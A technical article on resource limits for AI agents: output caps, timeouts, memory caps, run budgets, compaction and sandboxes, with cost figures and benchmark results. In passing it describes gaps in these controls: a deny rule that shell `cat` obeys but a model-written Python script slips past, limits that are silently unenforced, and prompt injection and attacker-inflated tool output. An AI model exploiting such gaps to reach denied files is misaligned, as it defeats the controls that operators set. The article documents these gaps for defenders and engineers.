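# Resource limits on AI agents: output caps, execution timeouts and damage containment

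## What an agent can use up or damage, and the limits that apply

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or running a shell command. An action can return more text than the model can read, run for hours, use all of the computer's memory or delete something nobody meant to lose. A long series of cheap actions can also add up to a large bill. Resource limits restrict each of these. Timeouts, memory caps and file permissions are much older than language models, but the amount of text a model can take in is a resource that earlier programs did not have to ration.

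### One run of a coding agent

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a short session in which a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a TypeError, a common Python error, in a file called main.py. The request goes first to the harness, the program around the model that runs its tool calls and decides what text the model receives. (Anthropic describes its rival product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.) The harness adds its standing instructions and a list of the available tools to the request, then sends everything to the model, which reads it as tokens, units of text that average roughly four characters of English.

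The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for the harness to carry out an action. In this session, the call is the shell command `cat main.py`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command and gets back the file's contents, known as the tool result. Some papers, including *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026), call this an observation. The harness appends the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model, which then decides on the next step.

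Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and processes an agent can reach. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that the prompt describes which folders the shell can write to, what network access it has, and when the model should ask the user for permission. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting outside tools, run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own guardrails.

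In the session, main.py is small. Suppose the model had printed a server log of a million lines instead. At 80 characters a line, the log would be 80 million characters, or about 20 million tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at one call. Tirmazi and colleagues give it as 1,000,000 for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, so the log is about twenty times too big to send. A log of 40,000 lines would just about fit, and the harness would then send it again with every later call. Model providers reduce the cost of re-sending with a prefix cache, which stores computation for text the model has already read. The cache helps only when the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Bolin writes that this is why Codex appends a new message when a user changes the sandbox settings mid-run, and leaves the earlier messages unchanged.

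The model next finds the fault on line 42 and calls a second tool to edit the file, which is the agent's first change to anything on disk. This edit is correct, but a shell command with a mistyped path could delete the wrong folder. Claude Code takes snapshots of files so that a user can undo changes, but Anthropic warns that these snapshots track only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools. If a shell command deletes a file, the user may need a backup or version control to recover it.

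To check the fix, the model calls `pytest`, a program that runs the project's tests. A test with a forgotten debugger breakpoint can stop and wait for a keypress that never comes. The process prints nothing and uses almost no processor time, and from outside it looks much like a slow test. The model cannot intervene, because in this basic loop the harness calls it again only after the tool returns a result. Some harnesses try to prevent such waits. *Bash tool runtime*, a documentation page for an open-source agent, lists settings that disable pagers and text-editor prompts and reduce login prompts during unattended runs. These settings handle the common cases, but a timeout is still needed for the rest.

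A test suite can also allocate memory until the machine runs out. The harness, the user's editor and any database on the same machine share that memory, so the damage can spread well beyond the tests.

In the session `pytest` does finish, but its output pushes the history past the threshold at which Codex starts compaction, replacing older parts of the history with a summary to free room in the context window. The model no longer sees whatever the summary omits, which according to Tirmazi and colleagues could be the decision about the fix, the details of the test failures or even the user's original request. An agent that has lost the record of its own fix may well propose it again and rerun the tests, which refills the window. Retry loops can also start without compaction. For example, a test that fails because a server is down will keep failing however often the agent edits the code. By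 default, the loop ends only when the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists two caps that a developer can place on a whole run, on the number of turns and on the money spent, but neither is set by default.

### What each limit bounds, and who enforces it

These failures need separate limits because a timeout can't prevent a deletion that takes a millisecond, and a memory cap won't stop a command that sits idle. The table groups the limits by what they restrict. It uses Claude Code's settings as examples because Anthropic's *Tools reference* and its companion pages document all five.

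| What the limit bounds | Failure without it | Example in Claude Code | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes back (output cap) | A log of a million lines | Up to about 30,000 characters of a successful command's output reach the model; for anything longer it gets a short preview and a file path | Harness |
| How long an action runs (timeout) | A command that waits for input forever | Two minutes by default; the model can request up to ten | Harness |
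| What computing resources it takes (memory and processor limits) | A test suite that exhausts memory | An optional memory cap on Linux | Operating system |
| What the run costs in total (run budget) | A retry loop | Optional caps on turns and on dollars | Harness |
| What it can change (permission rules, sandbox) | A deletion in the wrong place | Rules that deny a tool or a path; a sandbox for shell commands | Harness for the rules, operating system for the sandbox |

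The rows simplify what happens in practice. A runaway log uses up both the model's context and the machine's disk. Claude Code limits the first with its output cap and the second by killing any command whose output passes 5 GB. Its timeout limits how long the agent waits, but not always how long the process runs, because Claude Code moves most commands that reach the timeout into the background and lets them continue.

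Enforcement can also involve more than one party. Anthropic lets the author of an MCP tool raise that tool's output cap so that large results, such as database schemas, do not hit the general cap, but the harness enforces a hard ceiling of 500,000 characters. For memory, the harness passes a limit to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforces it. If the harness fails to set this up, commands run with no memory cap and only a debug log records the reason. Anyone auditing an agent therefore has to check that a limit is active, because it can appear in a settings file without being enforced.

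Outside services also impose limits, which nobody on the agent's side can lift by changing a setting. GitHub, the code-hosting site, limits how many requests a client can make in a given time, and Anthropic notes that an agent that has not logged in often hits this limit. Similarly, a database that gives the agent a read-only account rejects any write, even one the harness allows.

Which component enforces a limit also affects the information the model receives when it reaches that limit. When Claude Code denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message as the tool result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. When the kernel kills a command for exceeding the memory cap, the result contains no mention of the cap, so the model has to infer the cause. When a run reaches its turn cap, the loop ends and the harness returns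 an error to the program that started the agent, so the model cannot respond.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

The easiest precaution is an instruction in the prompt, such as "do not delete anything outside the project folder" or "keep command output short." This makes the model less likely to request the unwanted action, but it does not stop the action if the model requests it anyway. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where the harness enforces the permission rules and the prompt affects only what the model tries to do.

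The request can fail in several ordinary ways. Claude Code loads a file of standing instructions at the start of every session, but Anthropic calls these instructions "advisory" and cautions that the model may miss some of them in a long file. Compaction may drop an instruction that the user gave early in the conversation. A web page or file that the agent reads may contain hostile text written to redirect the model, an attack known as prompt injection.

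A model can't enforce some limits by itself, even if it follows every instruction. While a command hangs, the model is not running and cannot stop it. When a command prints too much, the text is already in the history before the model can respond to its length. The model can take precautions, such as requesting only the first hundred lines of a file or setting a time limit on a command, but only when it predicts the problem.

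An enforced limit is one that a program applies regardless of what the model writes. One example is a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before each tool call, where it can block the call. According to Anthropic, hooks make certain actions happen every time, whereas an instruction leaves the model to choose whether to take them.

However, each program can block only the actions that pass through it. Suppose a user writes a rule that forbids reading a file of passwords. Claude Code applies the rule to its built-in file tools and to shell commands it recognizes as reading files, such as `cat`, but not to a Python script that the model writes to open the file. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for this case, because there the operating system prevents the shell command and every process it starts from opening the file. The sandbox covers only shell commands, while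 the harness's permission rules apply to every kind of tool. Anthropic advises using both.

Instructions are still useful, even though the sandbox provides the protection. A model whose prompt describes the sandbox's limits can avoid making calls that the sandbox would block, which is presumably one reason Codex includes such a description.

### Too loose and too tight

A limit can be too loose to protect anything or so tight that it stops legitimate work. If a command hangs under a ten-hour timeout, most of a working day is wasted. A two-minute timeout that kills the command makes a three-minute build impossible. An output cap set too low can remove the line that names the failing test. If the memory cap is below what the compiler needs, a correct program will not build, and because the error does not mention the cap, the agent may look for a bug that does not exist.

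Anthropic illustrates a run budget with an agent asked to fix the failing tests for auth.ts. In its first turn, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. It reads the source and test files in the second turn, and edits the source and reruns the tests in the third. It then reports, without another tool call, that all three tests pass. A cap of two tool-use turns would have stopped the run just before the edit, so the user would have paid for a diagnosis without getting a fix. Without a cap, an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a very long time.

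Approval prompts can also become less effective when there are too many. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve actions that might modify the system, but Anthropic says that after about the tenth approval the user is clicking through without really reviewing. One alternative is a sandbox, which fixes the boundary once and lets the agent work inside it with fewer interruptions. Claude Code also has a mode that skips the permission prompts, which Anthropic says to use only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent cannot cause damage. Even in that mode, Claude Code asks before running a command to delete the root of the file system or the user's home directory.

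## Why one long output can fill the model's context

The harness re-sends the whole history at every turn, so the model rereads each tool result until the run ends or compaction removes it. A long result that arrives early can take up context space and add to the cost of each turn for the rest of the run.

### How a result adds up over a run

Kumar writes the size of the context as a sum:

```
C(t) = C(0) + Σ [ o(j) + r(j) ]      over every turn j before t
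```

C(t) is the number of tokens that the harness sends at turn t. C(0) is the starting context: the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. At turn j the model writes o(j) tokens, and the harness then appends a tool result of r(j) tokens. All of these tokens stay in the context, so a 10,000-token result from turn 5 is still part of the input at turn 50.

If every turn adds 500 tokens, the model reads about 0.6 million tokens in total over 50 turns and about 2.5 million over 100, not counting the starting context. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total number of tokens read.

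The prefix cache makes most of this reading cheap. Kumar's formula for the cost of a run of T turns charges three prices:

```
cost = Σ [ p_cache · h(t) + p_new · (C(t) − h(t)) + p_out · o(t) ]      for t = 1 to T
```

Here h(t) is the number of tokens that the provider can read from the cache at turn t. The history grows only at its end, so the latest tool result is the only new input, and h(t) = C(t) − r(t−1). For a result of r tokens that the model re-reads n times, the input cost is r × (p_new + n × p_cache).

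A command that prints 512 KiB of text produces about 524,000 characters, or 131,000 tokens. At Kumar's example prices of $3.00 per million new tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones, the first reading costs $0.39 and each re-reading about $0.04. Over 40 further turns the re-readings add $1.57, for a total of about $1.97. Without a cache the total would be about $16. If the harness cuts the output to 30,000 characters, roughly Claude Code's cap, about 7,500 tokens remain and the total with caching falls to $0.11.

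The share of the window each version takes depends on the model. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the *GPT-6 Astra* page of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Several open models have windows of about 200,000 tokens.

| Version of the output | Tokens | Share of GPT-6 Astra's maximum input | Share of a 200,000-token window | Cost of one reading and 40 re-readings |
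|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 512 KiB | about 131,000 | 14% | 66% | $1.97 |
| Cut to 30,000 characters | about 7,500 | 0.8% | 4% | $0.11 |

The cache works only if the earlier prompt is repeated exactly, so if a harness deletes the log at turn 20, everything after the log is billed at full price once more. Truncating the log before it enters the history avoids this charge.

Real caches are also less reliable than the formula assumes, because providers delete entries after a time and lose them when a request moves to another server. Kumar simulated a nearly ideal cache on 600 published runs of coding agents, and 98.6% of the input tokens came from the cache. With such a cache, an estimate that ignores caching overstates the cost of a run about sevenfold. At 75% cache efficiency, it overstates the cost by a factor of 2.4.

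### When the window fills up

A long enough result can make the next request too big to send. A model with a 200,000-token window could read the 512 KiB log once. If the agent ran the same command again, the two copies would total 262,000 tokens, and the request would no longer fit.

Compaction may not save the run at that point. Codex starts compaction at a threshold below the window, while the history still fits, and has the model read the entire history to summarize it, as Tirmazi and colleagues describe. A history that grows from 120,000 to 251,000 tokens in one step exceeds both the threshold and the window. The summarizing call is then too long as well, so the harness has to drop something without using the model.

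More often the result fits but pushes the history over the threshold. A summary then replaces the whole history, so the agent also loses material unrelated to the log. Tirmazi and colleagues measured how much such a summary can lose. They put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether a given item was in the set. Answers based on the summary were wrong almost as often as random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for this kind of question, had a substantially lower error rate at the same size.

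A long list of arbitrary items is close to the worst case for a summary. Most of a coding session is easier to condense, but file names, line numbers and test names are also arbitrary. The losses accumulate because each later compaction starts from the previous summary. Codex displays a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate."

OpenAI has begun to change this design. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes in Codex across several context windows and search the earlier windows for details the notes omit. The announcement gives no measurements of how much the feature recovers. Searching lets the model recover lost details, but it must first infer that something may be missing.

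Costs rise well before the window is full. APIYI (2026), a reseller of model access, lists $12.50 per million tokens written to GPT-6 Astra's cache and $1 per million read from it. At those rates, the full log in the example would cost about $6.90 and the cut version $0.39. According to AI2sql's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, a software vendor's blog post, OpenAI also charges higher rates for requests above roughly 272,000 input tokens. If so, adding the full log to a run with 150,000 tokens of history could trigger the higher rates, which would then apply to later calls until compaction.

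Compaction also takes money and time. Tirmazi and colleagues consider a case in which Claude Fable 5 condenses a history of 800,000 tokens to 100,000. At that model's list prices, the call costs $8 for reading the history and $5 for writing the summary. Writing the summary at 65 tokens a second takes about 26 minutes, during which the agent does nothing else.

Long results slow ordinary turns as well. In *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied web-search agents whose context was 96.7% tool results by the fourth step. They trained a small model to compress each result into a few vectors, which the agent's model reads in place of the text. Token use fell by 70% to 89%, but running time fell by only 24% to 56%. Scores on four question-answering tests went up. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a harness that calls a commercial model over the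 internet cannot use it. The experiment still indicates how much time a search agent spends on text it does not need.

### Whether models use long contexts less well

The best-known early evidence is the 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle*. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), its main result was that six model families, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, answered most accurately when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input. Accuracy fell by more than 30% when the passage was in the middle. Those models are long out of date, and later tests have given different results.

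Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models in *Context Rot* (2025). Because longer tasks are often harder, the researchers kept each question fixed and changed only the amount of text around the answer. Accuracy fell with length in all their experiments. It fell further when they added a single distractor, a sentence on the same topic that does not answer the question. In their simple retrieval test, moving the answer among 11 positions had no notable effect.

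Chroma's most realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories. The models received either the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting the models reason before answering raised scores on both versions, but they still did better with the short one. Some failures came from caution. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days lay between two events and replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. The full history is close in size to the 512 KiB log, so the test is a fair indication of how such a log could affect a model from mid-2025.

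Retrieval over long inputs has improved a lot since then. In MRCR, a common test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests and the model has to find a specific one, such as the third. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026), a blog survey, lists scores on the version with eight such requests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% at one million tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and one million. In September OpenAI reported 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in the same range as GPT-5.4, and 100% for Astra between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, suggested that OpenAI may have solved a long-standing problem.

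Newer models do not always do better, though. According to All Things How, a technology site that summarizes Anthropic's system card, the score at one million tokens fell from 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32.2% for its successor, Opus 4.7. Anyone who moves a harness to a new model would have to test long inputs again.

MRCR is hard because the requests resemble each other, and that resemblance may matter more than length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on five small open models. Each input hid one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about the code. The text around it was either neutral, such as random numbers, or consisted of statements in the same form, some of which gave the river a different code. The reasoning behind the test starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the tokens it reads.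 The weight on the statement with the answer is

```
a = exp(s) / ( exp(s) + Σ exp(s_j) )
```

where s is the score that the model assigns to that statement and the s_j are the scores of everything else. A thousand unrelated tokens with low scores barely increase the denominator, but a few near-copies of the statement can halve its weight.

The results fit this account. With neutral text, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements at the same positions, it was 11% to 21% accurate. Across all five models, attention on the correct statement accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while length accounted for at most 8%. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so this relationship is a correlation. The retrieval test was also artificial, and none of the models had more than 3 billion parameters. Length did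 some harm outside retrieval. About 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 59.1% to 36.0%.

Liu's finding would mean that the content of tool output matters as well as its size. A build log full of progress lines resembles neutral text. Five successive runs of the same test suite are more dangerous, because each reports a different number of failures and only the latest is correct. An output cap limits only the number of characters, so it applies equally to both.

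An agent also has to decide what to do next while its failed attempts are still in its context. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, tested four large open models as search agents, with context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. As the history grew, the models increasingly gave up or offered an answer they were unsure of, long before the window was full. Even on questions a model could usually solve, many of its failures ended this way. Prompting the model to keep searching made almost no difference. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, the share of such endings fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

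Removing old tool results helped more. When the harness kept only the results of the latest three turns, GLM-4.7's accuracy rose from 33.8% to 42.0% on BrowseComp and from 65.6% to 80.2% on a related set with a fixed collection of documents. The trimmed agents also made nearly twice as many tool calls, so part of the gain comes from extra searching, which Xia and colleagues regard as the way trimming works. Hard questions also lead to long histories, which exaggerates the apparent effect of length. But among runs with a similar share of unproductive steps, longer ones still generally ended badly more often. Xia and colleagues left out closed models because developers usually encrypt those models' reasoning, so it is unclear whether a model such as GPT-6 Astra gives up in the same way.

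### How often large results occur

This matters only if agents receive large results, and Kumar's 600 runs suggest that coding agents seldom do. The runs tested two open models in two harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent, with 150 runs for each combination. The median tool result was between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the combination, and 90% of results were no longer than about 1,260 tokens. Huge build logs, the usual reason given for compressing tool output, appeared only near the 99th percentile.

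Edits accounted for 52% of all tool-result tokens, more than logs did, because the editing tool returns the changed part of the file. The average edit result was 787 tokens, compared with 294 for reading files and running commands. Shortening the edit results would remove source code that the agent is working on.

Kumar then asked why some runs cost more than others. The number of turns explained 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, and the average size of a result explained 4%. The 10% of runs with the most turns cost about seven times as much as the 10% with the fewest, although the typical result in the longer runs was only half as long. Some of this is arithmetic, since a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. But cost rose faster than the number of turns, roughly in proportion to the number of turns raised to the power 1.23, as one would expect when each turn re-reads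 the earlier ones.

Tool results caused 66% to 74% of the growth in context. Kumar estimates that shrinking every result to a twentieth of its size, at no cost and with no loss of quality, would save 48% to 60% of the total bill. The 4% is therefore not the share of the bill that tool results make up. Average result size explains little of the difference between runs partly because nearly all the runs had short results.

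They were short mainly because SWE-agent's tools show a region of a file or a list of search hits instead of raw shell output, so most results are a few hundred tokens long. SWE-agent also caps output, but the cap is 100,000 characters, or about 25,000 tokens, which is far above the median. An agent with an unrestricted shell, or a search agent like those that Liu, Zhou and colleagues studied, lacks the protection of such tools.

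Even in these harnesses, few calls return large results, but many runs include at least one. Kumar found truncation notices in fewer than 1% of results but in 367 of the 600 runs. A run of a hundred turns has many chances to produce a very large result, and an attacker who controls a tool can deliberately make its results long.

One such result can be larger than everything else in the run combined. The average result in Kumar's data is about 450 tokens, so a hundred results total about 45,000 tokens, roughly a third of the size of the 512 KiB log. At the example prices, the median cost is about $0.41 for the tenth of runs with the fewest turns and $2.93 for the tenth with the most. The uncapped log alone would add $1.97.

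These figures may understate the tail because the dataset omits every run that reached its turn limit. Kumar points out that this would exclude an agent that kept re-reading a large log until it ran out of turns.

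## Choosing an output cap and what happens to the rest

To choose output caps, a developer can log the size of each tool's results, set a cap for each tool and another for results that arrive together, and decide what the harness does with text over the cap. A low cap does little harm if the model can easily fetch that text, but a lot if the harness discards it, so this last decision affects how low the caps can go.

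### Setting a cap for each tool

The harness should record the size of every result before it cuts anything, along with the tool's name and whether the call succeeded. The median, the 99th percentile and the maximum for each tool are more informative than the average. The log needs to cover at least a few dozen complete runs to include the rare large results.

Some text can be removed before the cap is applied. Terminal programs print color codes and redraw progress bars, neither of which helps a model. Pydantic's *Tool Output Limits*, a documentation page for a Python agent library, describes an option that strips the color codes before the library measures a result.

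The log often makes the cap easy to choose. Suppose 99% of an agent's test runs print fewer than 12,000 characters and the rest print between 200,000 and 500,000. Any cap between 12,000 and 200,000 characters cuts the same 1% of results, so the developer loses little by choosing one near the bottom of that range. File sizes usually have no such gap, so a lower cap cuts more results. It also helps to calculate how many results as long as the cap would fill the context window. At four characters per token, a 200,000-token window holds 80 results of 10,000 characters, about 27 of 30,000, or 8 of 100,000.

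Tools need different caps because their output has different natural units. In a tutorial on building harnesses, Vercel, a cloud-hosting company, suggests 500 lines for a file read, 50 matches for a text search and 5,000 characters for a shell command. Its search tool also returns the total number of matches, which shows how many the cap left out. A line cap also needs a character cap, since a compressed JavaScript file can hold a megabyte of code in one line. Anthropic notes that, in older versions of Claude Code, reading part of a file with an extremely long line could exhaust the program's memory.

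Many harnesses count characters and convert them to tokens at the same rate of four characters per token. *Result Size Management*, which documents the open-source tool-management library ToolRegistry, describes the library's token limit as an order-of-magnitude guard and recommends the character limit when the cut has to be exact.

A cap also has to cover every way text can reach the model. ToolRegistry's cap does not yet apply to tools served through its MCP adapter. Pydantic's cap does not apply to tool errors, because the model may need the full message to recover, so a tool that copies an entire log into its error message would bypass it.

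### Results that arrive together

A model can request several tool calls in one turn, and a cap on each result does not limit their combined size. Suppose an agent reads ten server logs in parallel under a cap of 50,000 characters per result, and each log is exactly that long. All ten logs are returned in full and together add 500,000 characters, or about 125,000 tokens. That is almost as much as the 512 KiB log in the earlier example, and it fills 63% of a 200,000-token window. At the same example prices, reading the logs once and re-reading them 40 times costs $1.88.

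The remedy is a second cap on the total output for a turn. The harness sends all the results to the model in one request, so it can measure their combined size before sending them. With a group cap of 100,000 characters, each of the ten logs gets 10,000, and the cost falls to $0.38.

Equal shares waste room when the results differ in size. If seven results have 2,000 characters each and three have 50,000, a limit of 10,000 for each would cut the three long ones and leave 56,000 characters of the group cap unused. The harness can instead go through the results from the shortest to the longest and recompute the share each time:

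```
share = (group cap − characters already allotted) / results still to place
```

A result shorter than its share passes through uncut. Here the seven short results use 14,000 characters in total, and the three long ones get about 28,700 each.

Other settings may not fill this gap. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, a guide to the company's agent software, describes a total budget that applies only to old tool calls. Pydantic applies its size thresholds to each result separately, so ten parallel results of 9,900 characters each would all pass its default threshold of 10,000 characters.

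### What to do with the excess

| Handling | When it fits | What the model loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the start | Schemas, file headers, compilers whose first error causes the rest | Everything after the cut, including final totals | No extra calls |
| Keep the end | Most build and test output | The opening lines and early warnings | No extra calls |
| Keep both ends | Output of unknown shape | The middle | No extra calls |
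| Cut by whole records | Query results, JSON lists | The omitted records | Code that parses the format |
| Return pages | Source files, long documents | Nothing, if the model reads on | One turn for each further page |
| Summarize with a model | Web pages and prose, given a clear question | Whatever the summary omits | One model call over the full text |
| Spill to file | Logs and other searchable text | Nothing, if the model looks | Disk space, and a turn for each look |
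| Process in code | Tables, numerical data, input for another tool | Sight of the data beyond a preview | An environment that runs code and holds the data |

Truncation takes the least computation and is the easiest option to build. Pydantic recommends keeping the start of a file and the end of build or test output, where errors tend to come last. But a C compiler that cannot find one header file may print hundreds of further errors, and only the first is worth reading. Keeping both ends is a reasonable compromise when the developer does not know what a command will print, and both Pydantic's truncation and ToolRegistry's do this by default.

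Cutting JSON at a fixed character can make it impossible to parse, so ToolRegistry removes whole items from a JSON result and records how many it removed. In an example from its documentation, the model receives two items and a note that 198 more are missing. If the shortened document and its note don't fit under the cap, the library cuts the result as plain text. Even when the JSON is valid, the model can still get the total wrong if it counts the items it sees and overlooks the note.

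Paging loses nothing in principle, but it can take many turns. When a whole file exceeds the limit for one read, Claude Code returns the first page with a notice of how much the model received and how to request more. Reading the 512 KiB log in pages of 30,000 characters takes 18 calls and still puts the whole log in the context.

*SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced the harness of the same name, measures how much harm paging can do. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo attempt SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent solved 18.0% of the issues when a search tool returned all matches in one compact list. When it had to request matches one at a time, it solved 12.0%, fewer than the 15.7% it solved with no special search tool. It tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget or context. A current model may be more selective, but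 showing the number of matches and providing a way to narrow the search would still make this behavior less likely.

Summarizing with a model works well when the agent has a clear question about the text. Claude Code's web tool, WebFetch, usually takes a page and a prompt, runs a separate model call on the page, and returns only that call's answer. Anthropic describes this as "lossy by design." If the answer omits a topic, the page may still cover it, because the prompt may not have included it. A subagent, which is a second agent with its own context window, works similarly but can explore the material over several turns before reporting back. With either method, a model has to read the full text once. For the 512 KiB log, that costs at least $0.39 at the example prices, while the truncated version cost $0.11 over the entire run, though a cheaper model would narrow the difference.

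Spilling to a file is the best general choice for logs. The harness saves the full result and gives the model a preview along with a path or identifier. Pydantic's library adds a tool that lets the model read any range of lines, including ranges counted from the end, or search for a fixed string. The search does not accept regular expressions, because a badly written one could hang the machine. Compact JSON puts a structured result on a single line, so a tool that pages by line cannot divide it into pages. Pydantic provides an alternative format that writes each record on its own line.

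Pydantic keeps saved results forever by default so that a later agent can still read them, but developers can set an expiry time. ToolRegistry saves nothing by default. When a developer turns storage on, the library deletes each result after 24 hours and removes the oldest ones early if the directory exceeds 64 MiB. That limit covers all users of a shared server, so one user's results can cause another's to be deleted. If a log contains passwords or customer data, every saved copy needs the same protection as the original.

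Spilling helps only if the model goes back to the file. If the agent only needs to count data, filter it or pass it on, it can do that in code, and the data never has to come back as text. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which the model works in a live Python session. A list of 100 integers appears in the prompt as a variable name, the length, and the first and last five values. The variable holds the full list, so the model's code can loop over all of it. The same preview would stand in for a table with millions of rows. However, the model may write its code for the rows it can see and mishandle an odd value in the middle.

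The framework is not essential, because Furgale and colleagues observe that models already improvise this in the shell by saving output to a file and running further commands on it. If a harness has saved a test log to a file, the model can run `grep -c FAILED` to count the lines that report a failure, which adds one number to the context.

*Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (Labate, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler version in which the model never writes code. A wrapper around each tool stores large results in memory and returns a pointer, a short name for the stored value. When the model passes the pointer to the next tool, that tool's wrapper replaces it with the data. In the first test, one tool described a molecule as a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 numbers and a second searched for molecules with similar grids. The run failed with the grid in the prompt because the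 request was too large. With pointers, the agent finished, using an average of 1,234 tokens over 50 runs. Labate and colleagues estimate that the grid alone would have brought the total to 20.8 million tokens.

Their second test used a safety data sheet short enough for both methods. The average token count fell from 6,411 to 842, and the average time from 43 seconds to 11. These token counts are hard to interpret. The published log of one run in the first test lists four model calls of between 1,594 and 2,906 tokens each, so an average of 1,234 for a whole run must leave something out. If it leaves out the standing instructions, the bill would fall less than sevenfold. Both tasks also suited the method unusually well, since the model only had to carry data from one tool to the next. An agent that debugs from a log needs to read selected parts of a stored value, which Labate and colleagues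 list as future work.

A harness can combine several of these methods. In one example from Pydantic's documentation, the library truncates results from 5,000 characters, summarizes them from 20,000 and spills them from 100,000. Medium-sized results therefore lose more information than the largest ones. Spilling everything above a single threshold is simpler and loses less. This is Pydantic's default, and the library falls back to truncation if it cannot write the file.

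### Defaults in current software

Default caps on text range from 10,000 to 100,000 characters, though Docker's agent software has no default cap. OpenAI does not publish a single number for Codex, which uses its default for the model when the user sets no cap. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* has a line that sets the cap to 12,000 tokens, or about 48,000 characters, but the line is commented out, so Codex ignores it.

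| Software | Default output cap | What happens to the excess | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell commands | 30,000 characters read back from the output file | Path and preview after a success; an excerpt after a failure | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Claude Code, search for file names (Glob) | 100 files | A flag tells the model that the list is incomplete | Anthropic, October 2026 |
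| OpenAI Codex | Depends on the model; 12,000 tokens in the sample file | Codex stores only the permitted number of tokens | OpenAI, October 2026 |
| SWE-agent | 100,000 characters | Truncation | Kumar, 2026 |
| Docker Agent | None | If the user sets a cap, both ends remain | Docker, October 2026 |
| Pydantic AI, with output limits added | 10,000 characters | Spill to file | Pydantic, October 2026 |
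| ToolRegistry | 64,000 characters | Both ends remain; storage is optional | ToolRegistry, October 2026 |

The SWE-agent figure comes from Kumar's paper, so anyone relying on it should check it against the installed version. Pydantic's cap applies only if the developer adds the output-limit component to the agent. Docker Agent does not cap single results unless the user sets a limit, but it compacts the whole history when the history reaches 90% of the context window.

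Claude Code has two output settings that are easy to confuse. In recent versions, `bashOutputMaxChars` controls how much of a successful command's output goes directly to the model, up to 128,000 characters. `BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH` controls how much Claude Code reads back from the output file, up to 150,000 characters. Raising it provides more material for the excerpt after a failed command, but it doesn't directly give the model more of a long log from a successful build.

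An exit code doesn't always show whether a command failed. Many programs exit with code 1 when they fail, but `grep` also does so when it finds no matches. Claude Code makes exceptions for `grep`, `diff` and a few similar commands, but treats exit code 1 from any other program as a failure. If that program didn't actually fail, the model can receive an excerpt of the output instead of a preview and a path.

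Claude Code's handling of long output has changed over time. An older Anthropic page, *Claude Code settings*, describes `BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH` as the length beyond which the harness cut out the middle of the output. Comparisons of caps across harnesses therefore need to include the version as well as the number.

### How much output is useful

Little research has varied the size of a cap directly. The closest evidence in *SWE-agent* concerns the window through which the agent viewed source files. With GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 problems, a window of 100 lines gave the best result:

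| Lines shown at a time | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3% |
| 100 | 18.0% |
| Whole file | 12.7% |

The agent solved 16 more problems with the 100-line window than with the whole file, and 11 more than with the 30-line window. The 11-problem difference is small enough that it could be chance. The 16-problem difference is more convincing, and it fits the evidence that models of that generation handled long inputs badly. The model tested, GPT-4 Turbo, is long out of date, so this result is not a recommendation to use 100 lines today. A developer can repeat the comparison cheaply by running the same few dozen tasks at low, medium and high caps and recording the success rate, the cost and the number of repeated reads.

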